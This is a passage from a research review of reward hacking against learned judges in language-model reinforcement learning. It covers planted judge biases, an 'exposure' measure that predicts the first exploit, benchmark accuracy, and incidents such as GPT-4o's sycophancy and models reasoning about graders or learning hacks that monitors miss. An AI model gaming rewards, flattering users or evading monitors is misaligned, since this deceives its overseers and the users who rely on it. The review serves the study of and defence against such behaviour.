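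Using the exact checker for some steps helped more against plateaus than against collapse. One exact step in ten was enough to offset most of the damage from "Certainly", but preventing collapse with "python" took one in two. In most cases the policies still kept the trigger and learned to put it in correct answers. The flawed checker then accepted every answer, so the policy learned only from the exact steps.

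A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same three outcomes, so they are not confined to very small models. But the results come from a single task with hand-made errors, and a real judge has many flaws at once.

### Planted biases in rubric judges

Wang and colleagues built a similar environment for open-ended tasks, called CHERRL. One judge scores the answer against a rubric, and a second checks for a chosen feature. The training reward is

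$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The researchers can therefore follow the clean score and the bonus separately. They planted four biases, one per run, in each of two datasets, one of general instructions and one of medical conversations. The biases favoured certain words, a tone of blessing, self-praise, and a particular output format.

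The policy, Qwen3-4B, exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. Onset is the first step at which the training reward has diverged from the clean score and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers. The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began.

| Dataset | Bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
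|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessing tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Output format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

If 10% of good answers and 17% of the others contain self-praise, the odds ratio is (0.10/0.90)/(0.17/0.83), or 0.54. Self-praise was therefore more common in weaker answers at the start. Learning to do the task well tended to reduce it, and the bonus took more than 450 steps to overcome this effect. Favoured words and the blessing tone appeared about equally in good and poor answers, so learning the task did not suppress them. The explanation resembles the one for trigger phrases in arithmetic, and in each dataset the biases follow the predicted order. But there are only three biases per dataset, and the odds ratio ignores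 how common a feature is.

The policy never exploited two of the biases, the blessing tone in general instructions and the special format in medical answers. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because it rarely produced either one, and that it would have needed a longer run to find them.

The format bias also spread slowly after its onset. For most of the other biases, use of the feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. When asked to produce each feature, the untrained model succeeded at least 95% of the time for the other three but only 66% for the format. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

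The policy did worse at the task when it exploited a bias. Training without a planted bias raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but with the self-praise bias, the score fell to 36.1.

### Predicting the first exploit

Planted flaws reveal what matters, but a developer would want to know in advance which flaw of an existing judge a policy will find. Lyu and colleagues propose that it is the one with the highest exposure, which they define as

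$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat p \cdot \text{FPR}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step (256 in their runs), $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that consist of a given pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is the number of rewards that the pattern can expect to earn per step when training begins. The judge determines the false-positive rate, and the policy determines $\hat p$, its propensity.

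They tested 14 patterns, including lone symbols, gibberish, openers like "Thought process:" and bare claims that the answer is correct. A policy of this size almost never writes these by itself, and only 19 of 174,760 answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fitted any of them. To make the patterns more common, the researchers briefly fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every pattern was tested at every share.

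The main experiment had 36 runs. In 24 of them, four judges each trained the three policies on hard problems and on easy ones. In nine more, three other judges, held back to test the predictions, trained the same policies on hard problems. The last three runs used a policy without planted patterns. Before training, the researchers measured each pattern's false-positive rate on 471 problems and its propensity in 4,000 sampled answers, and recorded the exposures.

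Policies exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern they exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither measure but had the highest product of the two. The lowest exposure of any exploited pattern was 1.92 rewards per step. Using that value as a cut-off, the researchers correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with held-out judges.

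The false-positive rate is a poor guide to which pattern is exploited first, but it still separates exploited patterns from unexploited ones well. Across the runs with the first four judges, it did so with an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure.

The experiment also helps explain Huang and colleagues' puzzle, because it included both of their judges. The more accurate, fine-tuned judge accepts a lone opening brace almost five times as often as the original, a much wider gap than the averages for all symbol-only answers suggest. All three policies trained on hard problems exploited the fine-tuned judge. Only one exploited the original judge, and it was the only one for which a pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92. The original judge may therefore have avoided being exploited because the policy rarely wrote the strings that judge accepts.

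### A worked example

Lyu and colleagues ran six more tests in which they planted just two patterns, which together appeared in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors would predict different winners. In one test, both patterns claimed without proof that the answer was right, one by citing an advanced analysis and the other by referring vaguely to theorems.

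| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Judge's false-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Advanced analysis" | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| "Theorems" | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |

The exposure for "advanced analysis" is 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or 3.3 rewards per step, and the exposure for "theorems" is 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90, or 1.4. An audit of the judge alone would have flagged "theorems", because the judge rewards that pattern more often when it appears. But the policy exploited "advanced analysis" first, at step 60, and had stopped writing the "theorems" pattern by the time that pattern could have taken over. In all six tests, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure.

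It also predicts roughly when exploitation begins. If a pattern needs about $K$ rewards to take hold and earns $x$ per step, it should take about $K/x$ steps. In the main runs, the best fit for the first exploits was

$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}$$

so doubling the exposure roughly halves the time. For "advanced analysis", the formula gives step 82, with a 90% window from 44 to 153. The windows were wide, and in all six two-pattern tests exploitation started earlier than the central prediction, though inside the window.

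Another four runs tested whether a developer could fix the problem by blocking one pattern with a rule. In two of them, blocking the pattern with the highest false-positive rate did not change which pattern the model exploited. Blocking the exploited pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, after which the model exploited another one. Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any.

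In the run where exposure failed, it had favoured a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge was already accepting 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the pattern did barely better than average and didn't spread. The average advantage of a pattern is

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

where $q_0$ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts at the start. This is 0.09 for the favoured pattern and 0.80 for the eventual winner, which the judge accepted 61% of the time. Multiplying this advantage by propensity gives a score that separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure did, with an AUC of 0.993. It ranked the winner of the failed run second instead of third.

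### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

The policy exploited the judges only on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. Easy problems were those it had solved five to seven times. The 24 runs with the first four judges form 12 pairs that differ only in difficulty, and in seven of these pairs the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. On easy problems, it did not exploit even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4, nearly five times the cut-off.

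GRPO's normalization is one reason. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and about 64% of answers to easy ones. By the formula for groups of eight given earlier, an accepted answer has an advantage of 1.87 on the hard problems and 0.70 on the easy ones. Each successful trick therefore pushes the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on a hard problem as on an easy one.

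A trick that works 61% of the time has an average advantage of about 1.0 when the judge accepts 20% of other answers. On easy problems, where the judge accepts 64% of other answers, its average advantage is −0.06. Training then slowly removes the trick, because the policy does better by solving the problems.

This protection should fail against a trick that works nearly every time. Wang's maths experiments support this, since the policy fooled some judges almost completely even though they accepted most of its answers from the start. The hard and easy problems in Lyu and colleagues' study also came from different mixes of sources. Acceptance rates differed just as much within a single source, but the researchers didn't train on problems from one source alone.

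### What exposure leaves out

The main reason for caution is that the planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than a developer would let through by accident. Without planting, the combined exposure of all 14 patterns would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted every one. If the timing formula held that far, exploitation would take around 10,000 steps, which is consistent with the runs without planted patterns, which showed no exploitation in 300 steps. A causal test therefore supports exposure as a predictor of exploitation under artificial conditions, but no one has shown that it predicts the collapses that arose without planting, such as the one Zhao and colleagues saw.

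The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters and from maths problems with whole-number answers. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned policies. Exploitation seemed more likely at higher doses of a pattern, with no cases at the lowest dose, two at the middle dose and seven at the highest, but this trend narrowly missed statistical significance.

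Exposure predicts only the first exploit. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the worked example with a different random seed, "advanced analysis" again came first, at step 50, but the "theorems" pattern appeared at step 70 and had replaced it by step 300. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, the group's average acceptance rate approaches that exploit's rate of 61%, so a pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time does better than average. In all six runs with a second exploit, the second had a higher false-positive rate than the first. In a long run, the pattern that the judge accepts most often may therefore still become dominant, provided the policy hasn't stopped producing it.

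An exposure audit also needs a list of patterns to look for. Many of the wrong answers that fooled judges in Wang's and Zhou's experiments were neatly written solutions with an ordinary mistake, and they contained no distinctive string that a developer could have counted beforehand.

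## Whether a judge's test accuracy predicts the model it trains

Developers can only be sure what kind of policy a judge produces by training one, which is expensive. They therefore usually compare judges beforehand on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers whose quality is known. The most widely used, RewardBench (2024), has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it prefers the better answer, so guessing scores 50%.

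This share is the AUC computed within each prompt. It suits GRPO in one respect, since GRPO also compares answers to the same prompt, so neither is affected if a judge is generous on one prompt and harsh on another. But like any AUC, it doesn't depend on the threshold for acceptance. A judge could order 95% of pairs correctly and still accept most wrong answers if nearly all its scores lie above the threshold.

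*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the original test. Most of its 1,865 prompts come from real users and appear in no other benchmark, and in five of its six categories the judge must pick the one good answer out of four. Leading judges score about 20 points lower than on the original. The four-answer format alone could account for much of that drop, because a judge that prefers the right answer to each wrong one with independent probability 0.9 picks it out of four only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. The sixth category has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A judge does well in this category if the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among its scores for right answers.

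The benchmark may also use a judge differently than training does. Malik and colleagues had prompted judges either pick the best of four answers or rate each answer separately from 1 to 10, and reported whichever method worked better. When judges rated answers separately, they often gave several of the four the same number. A judge could earn its benchmark score by comparing answers, then produce mostly ties when it scores them one at a time as a reward.

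Two other benchmarks more closely match particular uses of a judge. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, with 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check. Each of these prompts has 32 answers from one model, much like a large GRPO group. The best judges ordered about 69% of the pairs correctly in both the votes and the checkable prompts. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests judges that are given a reference answer and must decide whether another answer is correct.

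### Very inaccurate judges do harm

Yan and colleagues also trained policies against some of their judges. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than it was before training, and those with 92% or more improved it. The break-even accuracy could be anywhere between the two. It also depends on the test, because general-purpose models were about 20 points less accurate on the benchmark's harder items.

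An accuracy of 81% sounds too good to do damage. If half of the test answers are correct, it corresponds to

$$J = 2 \times 0.81 - 1 = 0.62$$

and random errors at that level should only slow learning. A policy that gets worse under such a judge suggests that the judge made more errors on the policy's answers than on the test, or errors that the policy could learn to trigger.

### Correlations with trained policies

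Frick and colleagues tested whether a reward model's benchmark scores predict what people think of the policy it trains. They had nine popular reward models each score 16 answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they then used DPO to train a copy of Llama to prefer the top-scoring answer over a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three models without this training.

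A reward model's accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of its policy's rating, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave most weight to the prompt categories where each reward model did worst. They suggest that strength in other categories doesn't compensate for a weak one, because a policy can exploit the weakness. How well a reward model ranked whole models, rather than individual answers, barely predicted its policy's rating.

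The correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine policies, however, which gives it a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, before allowing for the many metrics that the researchers compared. The policies were also close in quality, and the best would beat the worst in only about 56% of votes. The size of the reward model did not predict the outcome. The 7-billion-parameter version of one reward model produced a policy rated 1204, while the 20-billion version produced one rated 1173, slightly below the untrained Llama's 1178. Because DPO used a fixed set of answers, the policies could not learn new ways to exploit the reward models during training, so the correlation might be weaker where hacking is easier.

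Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, replaced people with a gold model, which let them study many more pairings. They trained ten reward models from the same base, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Every model took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as judges, which gave 90 pairings. They measured how much of the available improvement each judge delivered:

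$$\frac{\text{gold score after training on the judge} - \text{gold score at the start}}{\text{gold score after training on the gold model} - \text{gold score at the start}}$$

The rank correlation between this fraction and the judge's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. The judges differed only in how noisy their labels were, which ought to favor accuracy as a predictor, but judges of similar accuracy still led to quite different policies.

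If a judge's errors were pure noise, accuracy would be enough. Suppose again that the judge's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. A judge that orders a share $A$ of random pairs as the gold model does then has a correlation of $\sin(\pi(A - \tfrac12))$ with the gold score, and the part of any apparent gain that is real is the square of that:

$$\text{real share of the gain} = \sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(A - \tfrac12\right)\right)$$

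This is 10% for a judge with 60% accuracy, 50% for one with 75%, and 90% for one with 90%. Wen and colleagues derived the expected relation between accuracy and overoptimization under similar assumptions, but found that judges of similar accuracy led to very different amounts of overoptimization. The Meta and Yale experiments are a more extreme case, in which judges that agreed about equally well with the gold judge had opposite effects on their policies.

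### Good judges from the wrong family

Malik and colleagues' results show that how well a judge's test accuracy predicts the model it trains depends heavily on which judges are compared. They had each of 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven standard tests. The average quality of a reward model's picks had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. They then used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open instruction-following model, with PPO. Before this training, Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

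| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, decent to good | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, trained on a different set of prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three judges with the highest benchmark scores produced worse policies than any of the other eleven that weren't deliberately bad. These three were also the best at picking among 16 answers, so their weakness appeared only in training. Among the nine decent Tulu-based judges, a 19-point range in benchmark scores corresponded to a difference of barely one point in policy performance, and the best policy came from the judge with the second-lowest score.

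The correlation between benchmark score and policy quality is 0.72 across all 17 rows of their published results, but −0.72 without the three deliberately bad models. A benchmark can therefore identify terrible judges and still be misleading for choosing among decent ones. This may also be why Frick and colleagues, who picked their nine reward models from RewardBench's high scorers, found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and their policies' ratings. Malik and colleagues saw the same pattern in their PPO runs with RewardBench, PPE and a fourth benchmark, RM-Bench.

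It is unclear why the model family matters so much. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model or its relatives, so a Llama-based judge might reward the policy for drifting towards a style that doesn't suit it. They also found that a weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. They recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to a model from the policy's own family, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

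A possible drawback of that advice is that a judge related to the policy may share its blind spots. In Zhou's maths experiment, a Llama judge was harder for the Qwen policy to fool than a larger Qwen judge was. Malik and colleagues reported each run's best checkpoint, so a judge would still look good in their table if its policy improved and then collapsed. Their results measure how much a judge can improve a policy, but give little evidence about how long the policy could train before it learned to fool the judge.

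### Accuracy that training has no use for

A judge can score higher on a fixed test by avoiding errors that wouldn't have mattered in training. xVerify, which Huang and colleagues found hard to fool, is far more accurate than the rule-based checker Math-Verify at deciding whether maths answers are correct. Gupta and Joshi report that it improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when used as a training reward.

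The likely reason is that rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers in formats they don't recognize. Those errors persist on a fixed set of answers, but the policies in the xVerify study learned to put their final answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for, which left the more accurate judge with little advantage.

A judge with lower test accuracy can also train a better model. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a judge that grades each answer against a checklist. It scored below specialized reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies. One possible explanation is that the checklist criteria vary by prompt, so a single trick earns less reward. But the rubric experiments show that a policy can also learn habits that satisfy many checklists at once.

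The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from the team that built many of the models in these experiments, notes that reward models that scored higher on benchmarks did not necessarily produce better models after reinforcement learning. It also warns that tuning a reward model to one benchmark can make it worse on others.

### How judges go out of date

Razin and colleagues point out that a benchmark's answers are fixed, whereas during training the judge grades only the policy's current outputs. As the policy improves, its mistakes can become subtler and much harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi cite *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which a judge without reference answers graded the work of increasingly capable models. It caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems,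 compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

Overall accuracy can hide a decline of this size. The table combines those two catch rates with invented figures for the rest.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 40% | 80% |
| Correct answers accepted | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers caught | 68% | 17% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 79% | 79% |
| $J$ | 0.63 | 0.12 |

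The judge has the same accuracy in both columns because the stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for it to miss. But $J$ has fallen by four-fifths, so even if all the errors were random, the judge would provide a much weaker training signal.

No one trained a policy against the judge in that experiment, so capability alone can cause the decline. Gupta and Joshi also cite a reward model for individual reasoning steps that became less accurate as reinforcement learning went on. They regard the decline for judges that have a reference answer as a hypothesis that still needs testing in training.

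Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied what happens when a developer keeps using the same judge for the next generation of models. They collected answers to competition maths problems from older models, which solved 17 to 26% of them, and from newer models, which solved 42 to 50%. They then trained three judges, each with three methods, to pick the correct one of two answers from the same model. A judge's choice counted as correct only if it picked the right answer whichever order the two answers appeared in.

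All nine judges trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining on the newer answers improved accuracy on them in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so the drop was partly due to outdated training data, though the newer pairs may also be harder. Judges trained on newer answers had less trouble with older ones, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher on them than judges trained on older answers. Training first on older answers and then on newer ones gave the most even results. The judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training.

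The six-point loss is much smaller than the fall from 68% to 17%, but the two studies measure different things. Singh and colleagues' judges compare a right answer with a wrong one, while the judge in the other study accepts or rejects a single answer. A judge may still pick the right answer from a pair even after it has begun to accept both answers when judged separately. Its accuracy on pairs could therefore stay high while its false-positive rate climbs.

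### What to measure instead

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training. It makes sense to measure these rates during training too, because policies in several experiments fooled their judges within a few dozen steps. The judge should be measured with the same prompt, scoring format and threshold as in training.

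Wen and colleagues' results partly count against the idea that a judge is best tested on answers from the model it will train. When they used such answers instead of RewardBench's mixture, the correlation between accuracy and the outcome fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.65, for PPO. But these were answers from before training. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome better when the test compared answers that the gold model ranked near the top with middling ones. The researchers think this is because PPO pushes the policy towards highly ranked answers, so a check at the start can't replace later ones. Accuracy also predicted PPO's results less well as they rewrote more of the test prompts.

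The two error rates need to be separate because judges with similar accuracy can err in opposite directions. Gupta and Joshi give figures for two judges of maths answers. One, a reward model called AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The other, a language model acting as judge, accepted 33.6% and rejected 16.2%. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, their accuracies would be 79% and 75%. The first would discard a lot of good work, but it offers a policy far fewer false positives to learn from. (Its 2.0% comes from artificially corrupted answers, and Malik and colleagues found that judges catch deliberately introduced factual errors more easily than natural ones.)

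Researchers disagree about which single number to watch. Plesner and colleagues favor precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and Rad and colleagues favor $J$. But precision rises during training whenever the policy gets better. In the table above, it goes from 66% to 82% while the judge becomes nearly useless at catching mistakes. $J$ would show the decline, but like accuracy, it doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives.

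Measuring the false-positive rate takes many labels because only wrong answers count toward it. If the rate is around 30%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 320 wrong answers. A policy that is right 80% of the time has to write 1,600 answers to supply them, and all 1,600 need labels from a source other than the judge. A trick that appears in one answer in 10,000 would probably still be missing from the sample, so Gupta and Joshi also recommend testing the judge with answers designed to fool it.

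## What developers report from training released models

Most of the experiments so far used small policies and runs of a few hundred steps, and in some of them researchers planted the flaws themselves. Several developers have described failures caused by a learned reward in models they released or used in production. Their accounts show that such failures happen at full scale, but are weaker evidence about causes, because a developer rarely repeats an expensive run with only the judge changed and often changes several things at once. Developers also choose which failures to publish, so the accounts don't show how common the failures are.

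### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek mostly avoided learned judges when it trained R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. For maths, programming and logic, it used automatic checks of correctness. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company chose this approach because it had seen policies hack learned reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining those models takes a lot of computation and complicates the pipeline.

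"Large-scale" here means far more training than in the experiments above. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a companion model, using only automatic checks. The training took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers, about 70 times as many as in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs. The judge that matched an answer key in the maths experiments was used for only 100 training steps, so its success doesn't contradict DeepSeek's caution.

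Because helpfulness has no answer key, DeepSeek trained a reward model for it on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, chose the better answer in each pair. To guard against known biases, DeepSeek had V3 write its own answer before comparing the two, and judge each pair four times with the order randomized. DeepSeek also kept only pairs with a clear winner and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. The reward model had the same architecture as R1, plus an output for the score, so it was probably not small compared with the policy.

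DeepSeek still used this preference reward for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that more steps might lead to reward hacking. The KL penalty could not have replaced this limit. In the first stage, its coefficient was 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. It kept most of these settings for the second stage. A penalty measured from a moving reference may slow the policy's drift, but it doesn't limit how far the policy eventually moves from its starting point.

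The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), includes a plot of about 700 training steps in which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces competitive programming problems falls. The Codeforces axis runs only from 28% to 36%, so the drop was at most about eight percentage points. DeepSeek presents this as an example of the reward hacking it wanted to avoid, caused by biases in the reward model, but doesn't say which training run the plot shows.

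It would be a stronger example if the falling curve measured helpfulness.

The helpfulness reward wasn't meant to measure programming skill, and training on general prompts might have reduced that skill somewhat even with a perfect judge. In a comparable case from the same supplement, with no learned judge, DeepSeek rewarded a smaller model for keeping its reasoning in the intended language. That model's coding score also fell slightly, and DeepSeek accepted the loss because the output was easier to read. Showing that the helpfulness reward went wrong would require human ratings of the answers as the reward rose.

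R1's benchmark results don't settle this either. R1 scored 92.3 on the original Arena-Hard, compared with 85.5 for V3. But a language model grades that benchmark, and V3 used the benchmark's prompt format when it labeled pairs for the reward model. The training judge and the benchmark may therefore reward some of the same features.

### Recalibrating a judge during training

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on another Chinese reasoning model, describes a judge that favored long answers. Before training the policy, the developers tried to fix this bias with more varied data, examples designed to fool the judge, and changes to its architecture, but the bias often still appeared during reinforcement learning. They then monitored answer length throughout training and recalibrated the judge whenever the policy seemed to be exploiting the bias.

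This supports the view that a judge can pass fixed tests and still fail in training. The remedy resembles the periodic replacement of judges that OpenAI's researchers analyzed in 2022 but did not try. However, MiniMax's monitoring targets one known symptom and would miss a trick that leaves length unchanged.

### GPT-4o and user approval

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributes part of the problem to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, which it had added to the many signals it combines. New answers written during training have no user ratings, so a model presumably had to predict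 them, though OpenAI doesn't describe this step.

OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. A small calculation with invented scores shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the totals are

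$$\text{frank: } 0.8 - 0.3w \qquad\qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6 + 0.3w$$

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once $w$ exceeds one third. This preference can flip without either signal becoming less accurate. A better predictor of users' ratings might make the problem worse, because it would reward flattery more reliably wherever users like it. In this respect, the failure is more like a gap in a rubric than a mistake in applying one.

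Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive user trials and later called that decision wrong.

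The trials were a poor check on the new reward because they measured much the same thing. Their metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on them. A gold model that shares the training judge's errors is a poor check for a similar reason, though here the reward and the trials both drew on people's immediate reactions.

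OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days after the release. By Sunday, April 27, it had decided the behavior was unacceptable, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training techniques and let more users test models before release. In the later account, it said it had added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early-testing phase, and would block releases over behavioral problems even when user trials look good.

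OpenAI's account, which it calls an early assessment, doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and introduced fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so we can't tell from the recovery which one mattered most.

### A reward for playful language

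A later case involved a much narrower bias. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked for verbal habits and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since that model's launch. The company didn't consider this alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase.

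The main clue was that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 66.7% of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins but only 2.5% of its responses. Mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with this personality as without it. OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward for playful, nerdy language. An audit compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of datasets, compared with the roughly 50% expected from a reward with no such tendency.

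Outputs that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the reward responded to the words themselves. Comparing the rewards for answers that differ only in the creature named would separate the two explanations. Still, the case looks like an unintentional version of the favored-word bias that Wang and colleagues planted in their rubric judges.

The habit also spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. During training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI also found many creature mentions in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and earlier models had probably written some of them. A flaw in one judge can therefore affect a later model through its training data, even if that model never trains against the judge.

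In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and still had the habit. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, its programming tool. Users and employees had noticed the problem by reading what the models wrote, not through a sudden change in a test score or training metric.

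### What developers say about graders in 2026

Developers often publish a report called a system card or model card with a new model. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, cite the cards for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 as evidence that recent frontier models hack their rewards. Reward hacking includes cheating a faulty test or a badly configured task, as well as fooling a learned judge. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic writes that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that the company is fixing or removing training environments that encourage bad behavior. This statement gives little information about judges.

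Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that versions of several frontier models saved during training reason about what the grader will reward, citing system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI. This could limit the usefulness of Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure, because a policy that reasons about its grader might work out a trick it almost never used before training.

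Some developers use a second judge as a monitor and subtract reward when it detects hacking. Hu and colleagues explain that the model can then learn hacks the monitor misses, so a monitor that works early in training may fail later. They propose confining what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters and deleting those parameters after training. The method prevented hacks in their experiments, including some that the monitor had missed, but they tested only small models and simple monitors.

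### Exploiting a judge without changing the model

An optimizer can exploit a judge without changing a policy's parameters. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running systems that improve their own instructions, mostly for reviewing contracts. One language model rewrites another's instructions. The system then scores the results, often with a language-model judge, and keeps the rewrite if the score doesn't fall.

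In one case, a judge compared the system's explanations of contract violations with those of human reviewers. The optimizer identified keywords that the judge weighted heavily and instructed the system to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in finding violations did not change. Each compliance test had fewer than 20 cases and both figures come from single runs, but repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by at most one case.

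A judge with a reference answer can also pass on errors in the reference. In one case, a data-processing bug had marked a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. When the system correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge counted the report as a mistake, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the instructions.

Wahi also tried to improve a judge that rated the quality of code in 54 directories from 1 to 5. The judge exactly matched senior engineers' scores on 12 of the 15 directories used for tuning (80%). Across all 54, the same version agreed with the reference scores on only 28 (51.9%), which implies about 16 of the other 39 (41%). A language model had supplied the reference scores for those 39, so overfitting to the small tuning sample does not explain the whole drop.

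The table shows six successive versions of the judge on the full set.

| Change to the judge's instructions | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0.67 |
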